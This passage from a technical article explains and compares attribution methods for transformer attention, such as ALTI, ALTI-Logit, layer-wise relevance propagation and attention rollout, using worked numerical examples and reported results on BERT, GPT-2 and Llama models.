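| A | 1.50 | 2.25 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| B | 3.61 | 1.20 | 1.12 | 0.90 |
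| C | 5.22 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |

The length of the score gradient equals the length of the removal effect times 1 − αⱼ. The two lengths are almost equal for tokens that receive little attention. For A, they differ by a factor of 2.5, which is enough to bring A level with B.

The difference is greatest when one token has nearly all the attention. If its weight is 0.99 and its value vector is a distance of 1 from the average of the others, removing the token moves the output by 0.99, but the gradient's length is only about 0.01. Changing the score slightly hardly changes a weight that is already close to 1. Because of this effect, called saturation, a small gradient is not good evidence that a token is unimportant.

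The same gradient determines how attention scores change during training, which aims to reduce the loss, a measure of the model's errors. *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025) shows that a token's score rises if its value vector would reduce the loss more than the attention-weighted average does, and falls if it would reduce it less. *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport* (2025) derives the same rule and compares it to reinforcement learning, where a system learns to favour actions that turn out better than its average. If a token's value vector equals the output, as D's does, this gradient doesn't push its score up or down.

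### Gradient times value gives the projection share

So far, a change in the output has counted the same whatever its direction. Gradients can also measure a token's effect on one particular quantity. Let this quantity be u·o, where o is the attention output and each coordinate of u is how strongly the quantity depends on the matching coordinate of o.

With frozen attention, the gradient of u·o with respect to token j's value vector is αⱼu. Taking its dot product with the value vector gives the token's contribution:

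αⱼ(u·vⱼ)

The attention output o is the sum of the terms tⱼ = αⱼvⱼ, so these contributions add up to exactly u·o. If we choose u = o/‖o‖², each contribution becomes (o·tⱼ)/‖o‖², which is the projection share.

The projection share is therefore a gradient method whose target is the logarithm of the output's length, since the gradient of that logarithm is o/‖o‖². C's share is 0.25, so making its value vector 1 per cent longer would make the output about 0.25 per cent longer if the attention weights stayed fixed. A's share is −0.30, so lengthening its value vector would shorten the output. Measuring the effect on the output's length is reasonable, but later layers may depend on something else.

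The next table shows each token's contributions to each coordinate of the output. The value-path columns are computed with the attention weights held fixed. The score-path columns show how fast the coordinate changes as the token's attention score rises.

| Token | First coordinate, value path | First coordinate, score path | Second coordinate, value path | Second coordinate, score path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
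| A | −0.30 | −0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.15 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| D | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If later layers use only the second coordinate, C is as influential as B, though neither its ALTI share nor its projection share reflects this.

In the first coordinate, the two paths differ most for A. Its value vector subtracts 0.30 from the coordinate, but raising its attention score would lower the coordinate at three times that rate, because attention would shift to A from tokens with much larger first entries. Holding attention fixed leaves out this effect.

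### Gradient methods for whole models

In a real model, the target is usually a word's logit, and backpropagation computes its gradient through all the layers with respect to the tokens' input vectors. Several attribution methods use this gradient in different ways.

**Gradient norm** scores a token by the length of the gradient at its input vector. It measures how much the logit could change if the token's vector changed slightly. Arras and colleagues compute it with one run of the model forwards and one backwards, without freezing anything. The score is never negative, so it can't separate tokens that support a prediction from those that oppose it. It also ignores what the token's own vector contains. In a single head with frozen attention, the gradient at the value vector is αⱼu, and its length ranks tokens in exactly the same order as their attention weights. (In a full model the gradient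 also passes through the keys, the queries and the other layers, so the rankings differ.)

**Gradient × input** takes the dot product of the gradient and the token's vector, which needs about the same amount of computation and gives a score that can be positive or negative. Ideally, the scores of all tokens should add up to the logit, so that each token gets a share of the prediction. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) proved that in transformers they generally don't, because of the attention heads and the normalisation layers.

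The sum of all gradient × input scores measures how fast the target changes when every input vector grows by the same percentage. Layer normalisation cancels this growth, so the scores add up to almost zero. Attention heads have a different problem, which is that the attention weights shift when all the vectors grow. The queries and keys grow too, so each attention score, which is a product of the two, grows about twice as fast.

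In the running example, suppose that the queries, keys and values all grow in proportion to the input. The first coordinate of the output is 1, but its gradient × input scores add up to −0.85, so even the sign of the total is wrong if the scores are read as shares of the output. The total is negative because growth in the attention scores moves weight towards A, which already has the highest score, and A's value vector lowers the coordinate.

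**Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP)** avoids this by passing the logit back through the model as a fixed amount of credit. At each layer, it divides an output's credit among the inputs in proportion to what each one added. Ali and colleagues extend it to transformers by treating the attention weights and the normalisation scale as constants. They show that this gives the same rules as gradient × input with those quantities frozen, so it needs only a small code change and is no slower. Within one attention head, it gives the contributions αⱼ(u·vⱼ) derived above.

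This equivalence has a small exception when contributions cancel exactly. LRP's usual formula divides by the output, which is zero for the second coordinate in the example. The credit to distribute is also zero, so B and C would get nothing, whereas the frozen gradient gives them +0.50 and −0.50. Near-cancellation can produce very large positive and negative credits, so programs usually add a small number to the denominator to keep it away from zero. Constants in the model also absorb part of the credit, so the tokens' scores add up to the logit only if the constants are left out or counted separately.

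Like ALTI, LRP gives a token no credit for its effect on the attention weights. AttnLRP corrects this by splitting credit equally between the attention weight and the value. For the first coordinate in the example, the value's half gives A −0.15. The other half goes back through softmax to the queries and keys. AttnLRP uses gradient × input for the softmax step, which gives A a further −1.12 through its attention score.

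The size of that credit is hard to interpret, though, because adding 10 to all four attention scores would change A's credit through its score from −1.12 to −5.62 without changing any weight or the output. The credit also no longer adds up to the original total after softmax. Arras and colleagues defend this by noting that softmax can produce a nonzero output when all its inputs are zero, so part of the credit belongs to something like a built-in constant. They also show how to compute AttnLRP with modified gradients, which is simpler and faster than the earlier program.

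**Integrated gradients** deal with saturation by averaging the gradient over several steps between a neutral baseline, such as a vector of zeros, and the input, rather than using only the gradient at the input. The method then multiplies this average by the difference between the input and the baseline. The resulting scores add up to the change in the target between baseline and input, apart from the error caused by using a limited number of steps.

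A single attention score shows why averaging helps. If we let token j's score rise from minus infinity to its actual value and add up the gradient along the way, the total is the whole distance from the output without the token to the output with it. In other words, it is the removal effect. The token with 99 per cent of the attention, whose gradient was only 0.01, would get its full 0.99. (The usual method changes all the inputs together, so it doesn't reproduce the removal of each token.)

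Integrated gradients takes more compute, since every step needs its own backward pass. It also requires choosing a baseline and the number of steps, which is partly why Arras and colleagues left it out of their comparison. These settings can change the result a lot, and there is no good way to tell which are best without already knowing the right explanation.

### Choosing what to explain

All these gradient methods start from an output that the user chooses, such as the logit of "is" or the difference between the logits of "is" and "are". The difference is often more useful, because a word that raises both logits equally doesn't help explain why the model preferred one of them. Arras and colleagues use such differences between two verb forms in their experiments.

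Closeness to the attention output can't separate these questions, since each token gets the same score for "is" and for "are". The removal formula has this limitation too, as long as it only measures how far the output moves. One can fix that by taking the dot product of the movement with u:

αⱼ/(1 − αⱼ) × (u·o − u·vⱼ)

When the target is the second coordinate in the example, removing B changes it by −0.67 and removing C changes it by +0.56, while removing A or D leaves it at zero. A had the largest removal effect of the four tokens, but that effect was entirely in a direction that does not change this target.

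In a real model, u comes from the gradient of the later layers, so it accurately describes their response only to small changes in the actual attention output. Removing a token that receives a lot of attention can change the output so much that u is no longer accurate. Finding the effect on the prediction then requires running the rest of the model again.

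## From one layer to the model's prediction

After the first layer, the vector at each position mixes several tokens, so a later layer's score applies to a position rather than an input token. A high score for position 5 in layer 8 means that the layer drew on the vector at position 5, which by then may have little to do with the fifth token.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, compared attention weights with each word's importance to a model's prediction. They trained a six-layer transformer to decide whether a sentence's missing verb should be singular or plural. They estimated each word's importance by replacing it with a marker for an unknown word and recording how the probability of the correct answer changed. The rank correlation between these importances and the attention weights at the position used for the prediction was 0.69 in the first layer,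 0.10 in the second and 0.29 in the last.

### Multiplying the layers

Abnar and Zuidema's remedy, attention rollout, traces the mixing back to the input. It puts each layer's scores in a matrix where each row lists how much one position draws on every position, and the row sums to 1. Multiplying the matrices of all the layers gives each input word's share in each final vector.

Attention rollout builds the matrices from attention weights, averaged over the heads. To account for the residual connection, it gives half of each row to the position's own old vector and the other half to the attention weights. The table shows a model with two layers and two words, where each pair lists the shares of positions 1 and 2:

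| Receiving position | Layer 1 attention | Layer 1 row | Layer 2 attention | Layer 2 row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.9, 0.1) |
| 2 | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.3, 0.7) |

Suppose the model makes its prediction from position 2. Word 1 can reach that position by two paths. It can stay at position 1 in the first layer and move to position 2 in the second, which gives 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, or move to position 2 in the first layer and stay there in the second, which gives 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. The total is 0.52 for word 1 and 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.48 for word 2.

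These sums are the second row of the matrix product A₂A₁, with the later layer on the left. Layer 2 alone gives position 2 a weight of 0.7 and position 1 a weight of 0.3. Word 1 still has a slightly larger sum than word 2, because 40 per cent of the vector at position 2 already came from word 1.

Which row to read depends on the model. A BERT classifier predicts from a special token that stands for the whole text, a model that fills in a missing word predicts from the masked position, and a model that generates text from left to right predicts from the last position.

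In Abnar and Zuidema's experiment, rollout raised the last layer's correlation with word importance from 0.29 to 0.71. It did less well on a small version of BERT trained to classify sentiment, where its correlation with the gradients was 0.13, against 0.09 for the raw weights.

### How much the residual connection carries

The fixed half comes from a simplified formula in which a layer adds its attention-weighted average to the old vector. If the two are equally large, each supplies half of the result. They usually aren't, and Ferrando and colleagues criticise rollout for assuming that they are. ALTI keeps the multiplication but replaces the rows with its own proximity shares. It computes these from the vectors themselves, so they include the residual connection's actual contribution in that layer, at that position, for that text.

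The difference can change the ranking. Suppose that in the two-word example the attention weights stay the same but the residual connection supplies 80 per cent of every new vector. Position 2's row becomes (0.16, 0.84) in the first layer and (0.12, 0.88) in the second, and position 1's first-layer row becomes (0.92, 0.08). Word 1's share of the final vector is now 0.12 × 0.92 + 0.88 × 0.16 = 0.25, so word 2 contributes about three times as much as word 1.

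The error also compounds with depth. By Kobayashi and colleagues' length measure, a position in BERT keeps about 81 per cent of its vector at each layer. At that rate, after 12 layers, about 8 per cent of the final vector would come from the position's own word without ever leaving the position. At 50 per cent per layer, it would be 0.02 per cent.

The same multiplication works for translation models, which read the source sentence with one stack of layers and write the translation with another. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) multiplies the shares that the writing layers take from the source by the product for the whole reading stack, which assigns the credit to source words. It separately traces credit to the words already written.

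### What the product assumes

Rollout multiplies the matrices, which treats each vector as a uniform blend. If half of a position's vector came from word 1, the product assigns word 1 half of anything a later layer takes from that position. But a later layer may use only part of the vector. Suppose the vector is (1, 1), with the first entry from word 1 and the second from word 2. A later head that reads only the first entry passes on nothing from word 2, but rollout still splits the credit equally between the two words.

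The shares also can't be negative. If a word reaches the final position by two paths whose effects cancel, the product adds the two shares, and the word looks influential even though it had no net effect. ALTI has this problem in addition to losing the information that its cutoff at zero discards.

Feed-forward layers don't appear in the product because they move nothing between tokens. They can still change the proportions within a position, for instance by amplifying the part that came from one word and suppressing the rest. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (2023) extended the length measure to these layers, using integrated gradients for the non-linear step, and found that they alter the mixture both in models that fill in masked words and in models that generate text.

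Another problem appears with many layers, because multiplying matrices whose rows sum to 1 tends to make the rows alike. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, measure this with the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the largest Manhattan distance between any two rows. A coefficient of 0 means all the rows are identical. The coefficient of a product is never larger than the product of the coefficients. In the original two-word example, the layers have coefficients of 0.4 and 0.6, and their product has a coefficient of 0.24.

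Once the coefficient is close to zero, every position gets nearly the same ranking of words, so it hardly matters which row one reads. Biccari and colleagues found that the rows became more alike with depth in transformers they had trained to predict people's age from blood chemistry and similar measurements. They warn that this convergence alone is not evidence that a model has learned anything, and they don't treat rollout as a faithful attribution.

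In a model that generates text from left to right, the rows converge on the first token. Position 1 can attend only to itself, while every later position can keep taking in more of the first token. Suppose each position in a three-token text attends equally to every token it can see in every layer. After 12 layers, attention rollout gives the first token 94 per cent of the final position's vector. Abnar and Zuidema foresaw this bias and recommended correcting for the number of positions each token can see. ALTI's matrices have the same structure, but their rows should converge more slowly where the residual connection dominates and the first token's value vector is short.

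### From the final vector to a particular word

Multiplying the matrices doesn't let ALTI explain a particular class or word, because the product stops at the final vector. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), which applies attention rollout with the fixed half to an image classifier, notes the same limitation.

In 2023, Ferrando and colleagues removed it with ALTI-Logit. A language model computes a candidate word's logit as the dot product of the final vector at the last position and a learned vector U for that word. Because of the residual connections, the final vector is the sum of the position's initial vector and the outputs of all the attention and feed-forward layers, and each attention output is a sum of one transformed vector T per position. Leaving aside constants and the final normalisation, the logit therefore splits into separate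 dot products, and position j adds

Tⱼ · U

to the logit in each layer. This replaces the distance to the output. It is the frozen-attention contribution αⱼ(u·vⱼ) from the comparison with gradients, with the output word's vector as the direction u.

The running example shows what this changes. Suppose the attention output goes straight to the prediction, and the candidate words "is" and "are" have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1):

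| Token | Added to "is" | Added to "are" | Difference | ALTI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.30 | 0 | −0.30 | 0% |
| B | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 91% |
| C | 0.25 | −0.50 | 0.75 | 0% |
| D | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 9% |

B raised the score of "is" the most, but C contributed most to the model's preference for "is" over "are", mainly by lowering the score of "are". ALTI assigns C a contribution of zero. Ferrando and colleagues explain grammatical choices by comparing how much each token affects the scores of two candidate words. For "A report about the Impressionists has", they traced GPT-2 Small's preference for "has" over "have" to "report", the noun that the verb must agree with.

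In later layers these dot products again belong to positions, so ALTI-Logit uses ALTI's matrices to trace them back to words. It multiplies the matrices of all the layers below the current one, which gives each input word's share in each position's vector, and divides that position's effect on the logit accordingly. In the paper's example, the model predicts "time". In one layer, position 2 adds 10 to the logit of "time" and position 3 adds 4. The word "upon" supplied half of the vector at position 2 and a quarter of the vector at position 3, so its effect in this layer is

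10 × 1/2 + 4 × 1/4 = 6 logits

The other 8 go to other input words. The shares for each position sum to 1, so tracing the effect back doesn't change its total. ALTI-Logit repeats this for every layer and adds up the results for each word.

The dot products are exact once the attention weights and normalisation scales are fixed, but the tracing still assumes a uniform blend, in which each word contributes to the logit in proportion to its share of the position. Position 2's 10 logits might consist of 14 from the half that "upon" supplied and −4 from the other half, but ALTI-Logit would assign 5 to each half. ALTI-Logit can give a word a negative total, but only if the word's share lies in positions that lowered the logit.

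A simpler method, which Ferrando and colleagues call Logit, skips the tracing and treats each position as if it still represented its own word. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), which studies models that receive conflicting instructions, uses the same dot product to compare how much two groups of input tokens add directly to the next word's logit.

### What ALTI-Logit leaves with the feed-forward layers

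Feed-forward layers also contribute to the logit. ALTI-Logit records each layer's contribution at the last position but doesn't trace it back to input words, so the words' scores add up to the logit only when the feed-forward contributions are included. Of the methods that Arras and colleagues compared, only ALTI-Logit didn't trace contributions back through these layers.

This can hide a word's main effect. An attention layer might bring information about the subject of a sentence to the last position, where a feed-forward layer uses it to choose the verb. Ferrando and colleagues found what looks like an example when they split a feed-forward layer's output into its component vectors and took each one's dot product with the output words. One component consistently favoured singular verbs when the subject was singular. The subject must have influenced that component, but ALTI-Logit credits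 the resulting logits to the feed-forward layer and none of them to the subject.

### Information flow routes

Ferrando and Voita use the same proximity score to keep only the important connections in the model, instead of adding up all the paths from a word to the prediction. They treat the model as a graph whose nodes are the vectors at each position, before and after every attention and feed-forward layer. The edges are the attention heads, feed-forward layers and residual connections between these vectors.

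The procedure works from the top down:

1. Start at the final vector of the position that makes the prediction.
2. Score every edge that leads into it, using each edge's proximity score as a share of the total.
3. Keep the edges whose share is above a threshold τ.
4. Move to the nodes those edges come from and repeat until reaching the input.

Ferrando and Voita set τ between 0.01 and 0.04. The threshold applies to one node at a time, which makes the result harder to interpret as a measure of influence. A threshold of 0.04 keeps a chain of ten edges with shares of 0.05 each, although the product of those shares is about one ten-trillionth. If 60 tokens each supply 0.8 per cent of a vector, a threshold of 0.01 removes them all, although together they supply almost half of it. The routes also start from the final vector rather than a word's logit, so they are the same for every candidate word.

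The method's main advantage is speed. Most methods for finding the parts of a model that carry out a task rely on patching, which means replacing an internal vector with one from a contrasting text and running the model again. Ferrando and Voita's method needs only one run. They report that it takes 5 seconds to process a batch of 50 sentences, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC, an automated patching method.

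*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) lists information flow routes among the methods that the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark is designed to evaluate. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), the best average results on that benchmark came from EAP-IG-inputs, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of patching.

Ferrando and Voita also used their edge scores to study Llama 2-7B on 1,000 sentences from C4, a collection of web text. They grouped positions by which parts of the model contributed to them, and in one cluster, 823 of 826 positions held the first full stop in a text. At these positions, the attention and feed-forward blocks added almost nothing outside the first and last few layers, so the vector passed through most of the model nearly unchanged. The full stop served the same role for later tokens as the marker at the start of the text, even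 when it only ended an abbreviation, as in "St. Thomas". A route that leads back to such a full stop is therefore weak evidence that the punctuation itself affected the prediction.

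## How the scores have fared in experiments

In 2022, Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI by deleting tokens from a text and measuring how much a classifier's confidence fell. Later experiments tested whether a score identifies the word that a grammatical rule depends on, and whether it predicts the effect of blocking or replacing a token. ALTI did well on the small models of its time. ALTI-Logit's results have been mixed. Two of the newest tests don't include a distance-based score.

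### Deletion tests on BERT and similar models

Ferrando and colleagues used BERT, RoBERTa (a similar model trained differently) and DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT). Three of their four datasets contain text with a positive or negative sentiment: short sentences in SST-2, film reviews in IMDB and business reviews in Yelp. In the fourth, SVA, the model has to decide whether a hidden verb in a Wikipedia sentence should be singular or plural.

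The table gives the results for BERT. The first number in each cell is comprehensiveness, where higher is better, and the second is sufficiency, where lower is better. GlobEnc multiplies vector lengths instead of attention weights through the layers, and also includes the normalisation after each feed-forward layer.

| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Yelp | SVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI | 0.317 / 0.044 | 0.308 / 0.031 | 0.255 / 0.022 | 0.372 / 0.088 |
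| Integrated gradients | 0.223 / 0.084 | 0.214 / 0.060 | 0.111 / 0.024 | 0.315 / 0.171 |
| Gradient norm | 0.204 / 0.076 | 0.192 / 0.052 | 0.083 / 0.101 | 0.284 / 0.145 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 / 0.125 | 0.207 / 0.117 | 0.118 / 0.053 | 0.251 / 0.178 |
| Attention rollout | 0.074 / 0.270 | 0.090 / 0.185 | 0.076 / 0.102 | 0.108 / 0.292 |

ALTI had the highest comprehensiveness in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. It also had the best sufficiency in eleven of them and tied with a variant of integrated gradients in the other. The size of its lead varied a lot. On Yelp, ALTI's comprehensiveness for BERT was more than twice that of integrated gradients, but for DistilBERT on SVA it was 0.382 against 0.372.

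Ferrando and colleagues report that ALTI beats integrated gradients by an average of 58 per cent in comprehensiveness and 38 per cent in sufficiency. These figures match the averages for BERT alone across the four datasets. Across all twelve combinations of model and dataset, the average lead in comprehensiveness is 39 per cent.

One of the BERT figures is also uncertain. ALTI's comprehensiveness on Yelp is 0.255 in the main results but 0.221 in the paper's comparison of Manhattan and Euclidean distance, although the two should be the same measurement. ALTI comes first either way, because the next best score is 0.118. With the lower figure, ALTI's average lead for BERT would be 51 per cent instead of 58.

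The comparison leaves out two strong kinds of competitor: signed gradient scores and methods that work by deleting tokens. Ferrando and colleagues made every gradient score positive, so a word that opposes the prediction can rank as high as one that supports it. Deleting "charming" from a negative review should make the classifier more confident, which lowers comprehensiveness. A signed gradient score could rank "charming" last. Ferrando and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that deletion tests favour methods that delete tokens.

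Deleting words also produces unnatural text, so part of the drop in confidence may come from the damaged sentence rather than the lost evidence. This affects every method in the table, but it would help a score that happens to give high values to words whose removal badly damages a sentence.

The tasks may suit ALTI too. Each has only two possible answers, and the researchers used models trained for that one decision. The final vector probably holds little besides the decision, so a score that measures influence on the whole vector can do well even though it ignores which answer is being explained. The same score may do worse on a language model, whose final vector has to separate thousands of candidate words.

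### Distance against length

ALTI differs from attention rollout in several ways at once, so the main results don't show whether measuring distance is what helps. To find out, Ferrando and colleagues kept the transformed vectors and the multiplication through the layers the same and changed only the score within each layer. The table gives comprehensiveness on SST-2 for Kobayashi and colleagues' vector length and for the two versions of the proximity score:

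| Model | Vector length | Euclidean distance | Manhattan distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.134 | 0.300 | 0.317 |
| RoBERTa | 0.168 | 0.230 | 0.269 |
| DistilBERT | 0.157 | 0.292 | 0.332 |

Euclidean distance beat length on both deletion measures for every model and dataset. This is good evidence that length alone leaves out something important, but weaker evidence for distance in particular, because the experiment didn't test a projection, which would also take direction into account.

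Part of the gain may come from the proximity score giving less credit than the length measure to many small vectors. Suppose a position's own token supplies a vector of length 1, and twenty other tokens each supply one of length 0.05, nearly at a right angle to the output. The twenty lengths add up to 1, so the length measure gives these tokens half of the total, while the proximity score gives them almost nothing. Over many layers, multiplying length-based shares would spread credit across the text much faster than multiplying proximity-based ones.

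The choice between Euclidean and Manhattan distance matters less than the switch from length to distance. For BERT on SST-2, switching from Euclidean to Manhattan distance raised comprehensiveness by 0.017, about a tenth of the gain from switching from length to Euclidean distance. Manhattan distance had the higher comprehensiveness in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and dataset. The exception was BERT on SVA, where it scored 0.372 against 0.374 for Euclidean distance. The gains were larger for RoBERTa and DistilBERT than for BERT. Ferrando and colleagues suspect that Manhattan distance helps BERT less because BERT's vectors point in more varied directions.

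They also tried adding the normalisation after the feed-forward layer to ALTI, as GlobEnc does for vector lengths. It made a negligible difference.

A translation experiment compares distance with a kind of projection. In 2023, Ferrando and colleagues scored German source words at the attention layers that connect a translation model's reading and writing halves, and compared the resulting word matches with human annotations of 508 sentence pairs. They tested a small German–English model and a larger multilingual one. The table gives the error rate in the best layer, in per cent:

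| Score | German–English model | Multilingual model |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 48.6 | 96.4 |
| Vector length | 41.4 | not reported |
| Distance to the attention block's output | 38.8 | 36.4 |
| Smoothed gradients | 36.4 | not reported |
| Amount added to the English word's logit | 26.0 | 27.3 |

Using distance instead of length cut the error by 2.6 percentage points, a much smaller improvement than in the deletion tests. Taking the dot product with the English word's own vector cut it by another 12.8 points. But this score also uses the annotators' match between words, which the distance does not use. The experiment therefore supports choosing a specific word to explain. Comparing distance with projection itself would require projecting each vector onto the attention block's output.

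### Agreement between retrained models

One might expect an attribution method to give the same explanations for two models that make the same predictions. Ferrando and colleagues tested this with ten BERT models fine-tuned on SST-2 that differ only in the random seed used for training. For each pair of models, they took the top quarter of tokens in each ranking and divided the number of tokens the two sets share by the number that appear in at least one of them. If each set holds five tokens and they share four, the overlap is 4/6, or 0.67. They also computed the rank correlation over all tokens.

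ALTI's rankings agreed with one another more than those of the gradient methods on both measures, although the paper shows this only in graphs. Stable rankings are useful to a person auditing a model, who wouldn't want an explanation to depend on a random seed, but they are weak evidence of faithfulness. Two networks can reach the same answer in different ways, in which case a faithful method should explain them differently. A method that ignored the model and always picked the longest words would also produce perfectly stable rankings.

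### Agreement with grammatical evidence

Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI-Logit on sentences where grammar determines which earlier word should decide the next one, rather than by deletion. After "Phillip liked that smooth", for example, the word "that" calls for "horse" rather than "horses". They used ALTI-Logit to attribute the difference between the logits of the correct and incorrect words to the earlier words, and checked how high the deciding word ranked.

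The experiments used three sources of sentences. BLiMP contains pairs of short sentences, one grammatical and one not. The SVA sentences often place a noun of the opposite number between subject and verb. In IOI sentences, such as "After Lee and Evelyn went to the lake, Lee gave a grape to", the model should repeat the name of the person who receives something.

The measure is the mean reciprocal rank. A sentence scores 1 if the deciding word ranks first, 0.5 if it ranks second, and 0.25 if it ranks fourth. The table shows averages calculated from the individual results in the paper's appendix. Logit is the version without the tracing step. Erasure deletes one token at a time and measures how much the model's preference between the two words changes.

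| Sentences and model | ALTI-Logit | Logit | Erasure | Gradient norm | Gradient × input | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, GPT-2 Small | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| BLiMP, GPT-2 XL | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| SVA, GPT-2 Small | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| SVA, GPT-2 XL | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
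| IOI, GPT-2 XL | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.24 |

The tracing step, which uses ALTI's distance, helps only with some sentences. On SVA, where the subject is on average 8 to 16 tokens before the verb, ALTI-Logit clearly beats Logit. For determiners and nouns separated by an adjective, as in the "horse" example, Logit does better, scoring 0.95 to ALTI-Logit's 0.81 with GPT-2 Small and 0.93 to 0.62 with GPT-2 XL. When the deciding word is that close, its position probably still holds mostly its own content, and ALTI-Logit may attribute too much of the prediction to earlier words.

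Some failures also don't show up in the averages. BLiMP includes sentences that begin with "Even", where the model should continue with "also" rather than "ever". With GPT-2 Small, ALTI-Logit scored 0.42 on these, below the 0.60 of a random ranking, while the gradient norm scored 0.79. The random score is as high as 0.60 because only about three words come before the prediction.

Ferrando and colleagues also tested a larger version of GPT-2, a small OPT model and two BLOOM models with up to 1.1 billion parameters. They report that ALTI-Logit did best on subject–verb agreement in every model.

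A high score here means that the attribution agrees with the rules of grammar, but the model may have used something else. Ferrando and colleagues dropped two groups of BLiMP sentences for this reason. In "Many people have", a model could infer the plural verb from "many" as easily as from "people", so a method that ranks "many" first might be right and still score badly. Similar shortcuts may remain in the sentences they kept.

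A method can't be fully judged by both erasure and grammatical evidence, because the two disagree. Erasure directly measures how the model's preference changes when a word is removed, yet it ranks the subject lower than ALTI-Logit does. If influence means the effect of removal, erasure is correct by definition, and its low score shows that grammatical evidence is the wrong standard. If deleting words instead disrupts the model's processing, erasure is the unreliable standard.

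Two further results make it more likely that ALTI-Logit tracks something the model uses. In GPT-2 XL, the deciding words added less to the preference for the correct word when the model chose wrongly. For the IOI sentences, ALTI-Logit traced large contributions to attention heads in layers 10 and 11 of GPT-2 Small. Other researchers had already found, by intervening on the model, that heads in those layers promote or suppress the repeated name.

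### The verb test on newer models

In 2025, Arras and colleagues rebuilt the 2023 SVA test and found that it had treated the first subject in the sentence as the deciding word, even when the verb belonged to a different subject. After they corrected the labels and removed some invalid and trivial sentences, ALTI-Logit's score for GPT-2 Small rose from about 0.60 to 0.81. The corrected labels may not account for the whole rise. The SVA rows in the table above contain the labeling mistake, which probably makes ALTI-Logit look worse than it is.

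Their dataset has 29,000 sentences. They compared ALTI-Logit with LRP, AttnLRP and two gradient methods. They counted only sentences where the model chose the right verb form. The mean reciprocal ranks are:

| Model | ALTI-Logit | LRP | AttnLRP | Gradient norm | Gradient × input | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.808 | 0.706 | 0.634 | 0.551 | 0.353 | 0.360 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.852 | 0.754 | 0.658 | 0.546 | 0.408 | 0.360 |
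| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.623 | 0.533 | 0.814 | 0.366 | 0.407 | 0.326 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.557 | 0.622 | 0.764 | 0.311 | 0.413 | 0.326 |

ALTI-Logit is clearly the best method for GPT-2, and AttnLRP is third. AttnLRP is best for Llama by a wide margin, with ALTI-Logit second on the smaller model and third on the larger one. The order is much the same when methods are compared by how often the subject ranks among the top two tokens. When they are compared by the share of positive credit that goes to the subject, LRP narrowly beats ALTI-Logit on GPT-2, but AttnLRP still leads on Llama.

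Arras and colleagues write that they can't yet explain the difference, since most of the components in the two model families are similar. ALTI-Logit and LRP, which both hold the attention weights fixed, do better than AttnLRP on GPT-2 but worse on Llama. Perhaps Llama models depend more on changes in the attention weights, which the fixed-weight methods don't account for.

Attention sinks are another possible cause of the gap. In the examples that Arras and colleagues show for Llama-3.2-1B, ALTI-Logit gives a lot of credit to both the subject and the marker at the start of the text, while AttnLRP concentrates on the subject. Whenever the marker ranks first, the subject can score at most 0.5. If this is the main cause, leaving the marker out of the ranking would remove much of the gap, and this is easy to check.

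The comparison on BERT did not include ALTI-Logit, because that method would need a substantial redesign for models that normalise after attention. It also left out the original ALTI, which does work on BERT. The gradient norm (0.718) and AttnLRP (0.705) had the best results in BERT-base.

### Learning which heads to trust

Another way to judge a score is to ask whether it predicts the effects of many different removals. Cohen-Wang and colleagues built a method for this, AT2, that uses attention weights but learns how far to rely on each head. It works as follows:

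1. Take 2,000 example prompts and let the model write a response to each.
2. For each response, block attention to a random half of the tokens in every layer and head, and record how probable the response still is. Repeat this 32 times.
3. Average each head's attention from the response to each token.
4. Choose one coefficient per head so that the weighted sum of these averages best predicts the recorded effects.

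This training takes about 64,000 runs of the model. Afterward, explaining a new response requires only its attention weights. Within each head, blocking attention is the same operation as removal with rescaling.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. They measured how much the response's log-probability fell after removing the five highest-scoring tokens or sentences, and how well predicted effects correlated with actual effects over random removals. In the paper's graphs, AT2 beat the gradient norm and attention averaged over all heads. It roughly matched a method that learns a separate score for every token from many removals on the same prompt.

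Averaging attention weights across heads did especially badly on Phi-3.5-mini, while AT2 did well there using the same weights. Some heads are much better than others at indicating which input tokens matter, so poor results for averaged attention don't show that attention carries little information. AT2 did about as well when trained on prompts from a general collection as when trained on prompts from the task being tested.

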